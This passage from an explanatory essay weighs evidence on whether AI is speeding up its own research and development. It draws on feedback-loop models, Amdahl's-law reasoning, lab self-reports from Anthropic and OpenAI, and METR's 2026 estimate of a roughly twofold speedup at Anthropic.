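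The test largely avoids the problem of rescaling intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues measure an algorithm's efficiency by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability, and computing power has a true zero. Capability appears in the product once as a cause and once as an effect, so changing its units doesn't change the result. The choice of scale matters only if we ask whether capability itself, rather than efficiency, is accelerating.

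Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

They compare this with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

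This is a weak no, because the 9% is an average and the latest models may have raised productivity by more than that per point. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the gain per point was 6% at first and 19% at the end, and 19% is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the first number to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, below the 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up.

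Their calculation also assumes that people, chips and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) combine into a single quantity of research effort, so that past returns to human research can predict future returns to automated research. If machines tend to find small improvements and miss new approaches, predictions based on those past returns will be too optimistic.

AI may also speed up only part of the work of improving models. Suppose two steps in running a model use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. The self-amplifying skills, Chalmers's *G*, might also improve much faster than the skills most of the economy needs.

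*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar model, in which the change to self-amplifying progress need not happen at any particular level of capability. It can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast without it, for example because a company's research was productive to begin with. In a version with several organisations, shared improvements can make the field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Progress could therefore become self-amplifying while people still do much of the research, or fail to do so even after AI has replaced them all.

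### What the laboratories measured themselves

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index based on internal records, such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude led or did large portions under close direction. It did not work without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured.

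The rise is steep, but it is weak evidence of how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and sped up nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of another 64%, research would go 2.4 times as fast. These calculations treat shares of work as shares of time and leave out the time people spend supervising, so the true effect could be smaller.

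OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure shows how much work people hand to agents, and doesn't mean each agent-day replaces a day of human work.

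The agents also still needed help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the results and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

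An internal Anthropic study from October gives the most direct evidence of a human bottleneck. The agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would shorten such sessions by only about a fifth. A person can recover some of the waiting time by running several sessions at once, but their attention then limits how much the agents get done.

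Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT. The report also cautions that an agent's hours measure running time, not useful work.

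### Has progress already sped up?

Kwa quotes Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that AI's effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement. Kwa's estimate for researchers is compatible with this, because a 2.83-fold gain in their output less than doubles the overall pace after accounting for computing power.

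Mythos Preview looked like a jump in capability to many people. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, replied that it was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump. If so, the apparent acceleration would be temporary, because companies couldn't keep making increases that large.

METR has since tested this explanation at Anthropic, where it had access to staff, computing figures and results from unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports its findings. By October 2026, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On the company's own benchmark index, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR gives a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3. METR found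 that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development.

If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, although the range includes 2. It is close to the 1.8 from Kwa's calculation, which used code output instead of benchmark results. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, since the two figures have different starting points and both are very uncertain.

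In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. People are poor judges of such gains. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But even a true twelvefold gain would fit METR's estimate if it applied to only part of the work, since speeding up 45% of research twelvefold makes research as a whole 1.7 times as fast.

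METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up its own development, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and METR acknowledges that the company removed most of the evidence METR thought best supported its conclusions. The benchmarks favour tasks whose results are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

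### The last human tasks

Anthropic's researchers used Claude mostly as an assistant during this acceleration, and METR found that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. Systems with very uneven abilities can therefore speed up work on their successors while people still make the main decisions. Amdahl's law predicts this for the years before the last task is automated, and it is evidence against the idea that nothing changes until machines match people at everything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report from February, had already criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

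It doesn't follow that the rest of the change will be gradual. The tables for Amdahl's law show that at 50% automation, the speedup is similar whether machines are 20 or 1,000 times as fast as people, but at 100% it is very different. We therefore can't use early measurements to predict how large the last step will be. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the matter because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

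Knowing how hard the remaining tasks are for machines would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The same models still often failed at complex debugging, though they outperformed people on well-defined optimisation problems. So the last task for people may be an awkward piece of engineering or a decision whose results take years to appear, rather than research judgement as a whole, which many people expect to be last.

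People may also keep some tasks that machines could do. OpenAI lets only people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and governments could require something similar. If these decisions took 5% of the time that the whole research process used to take, research could speed up at most 20 times, however capable the machines became. The threshold would then depend partly on what people choose to hand over to machines.
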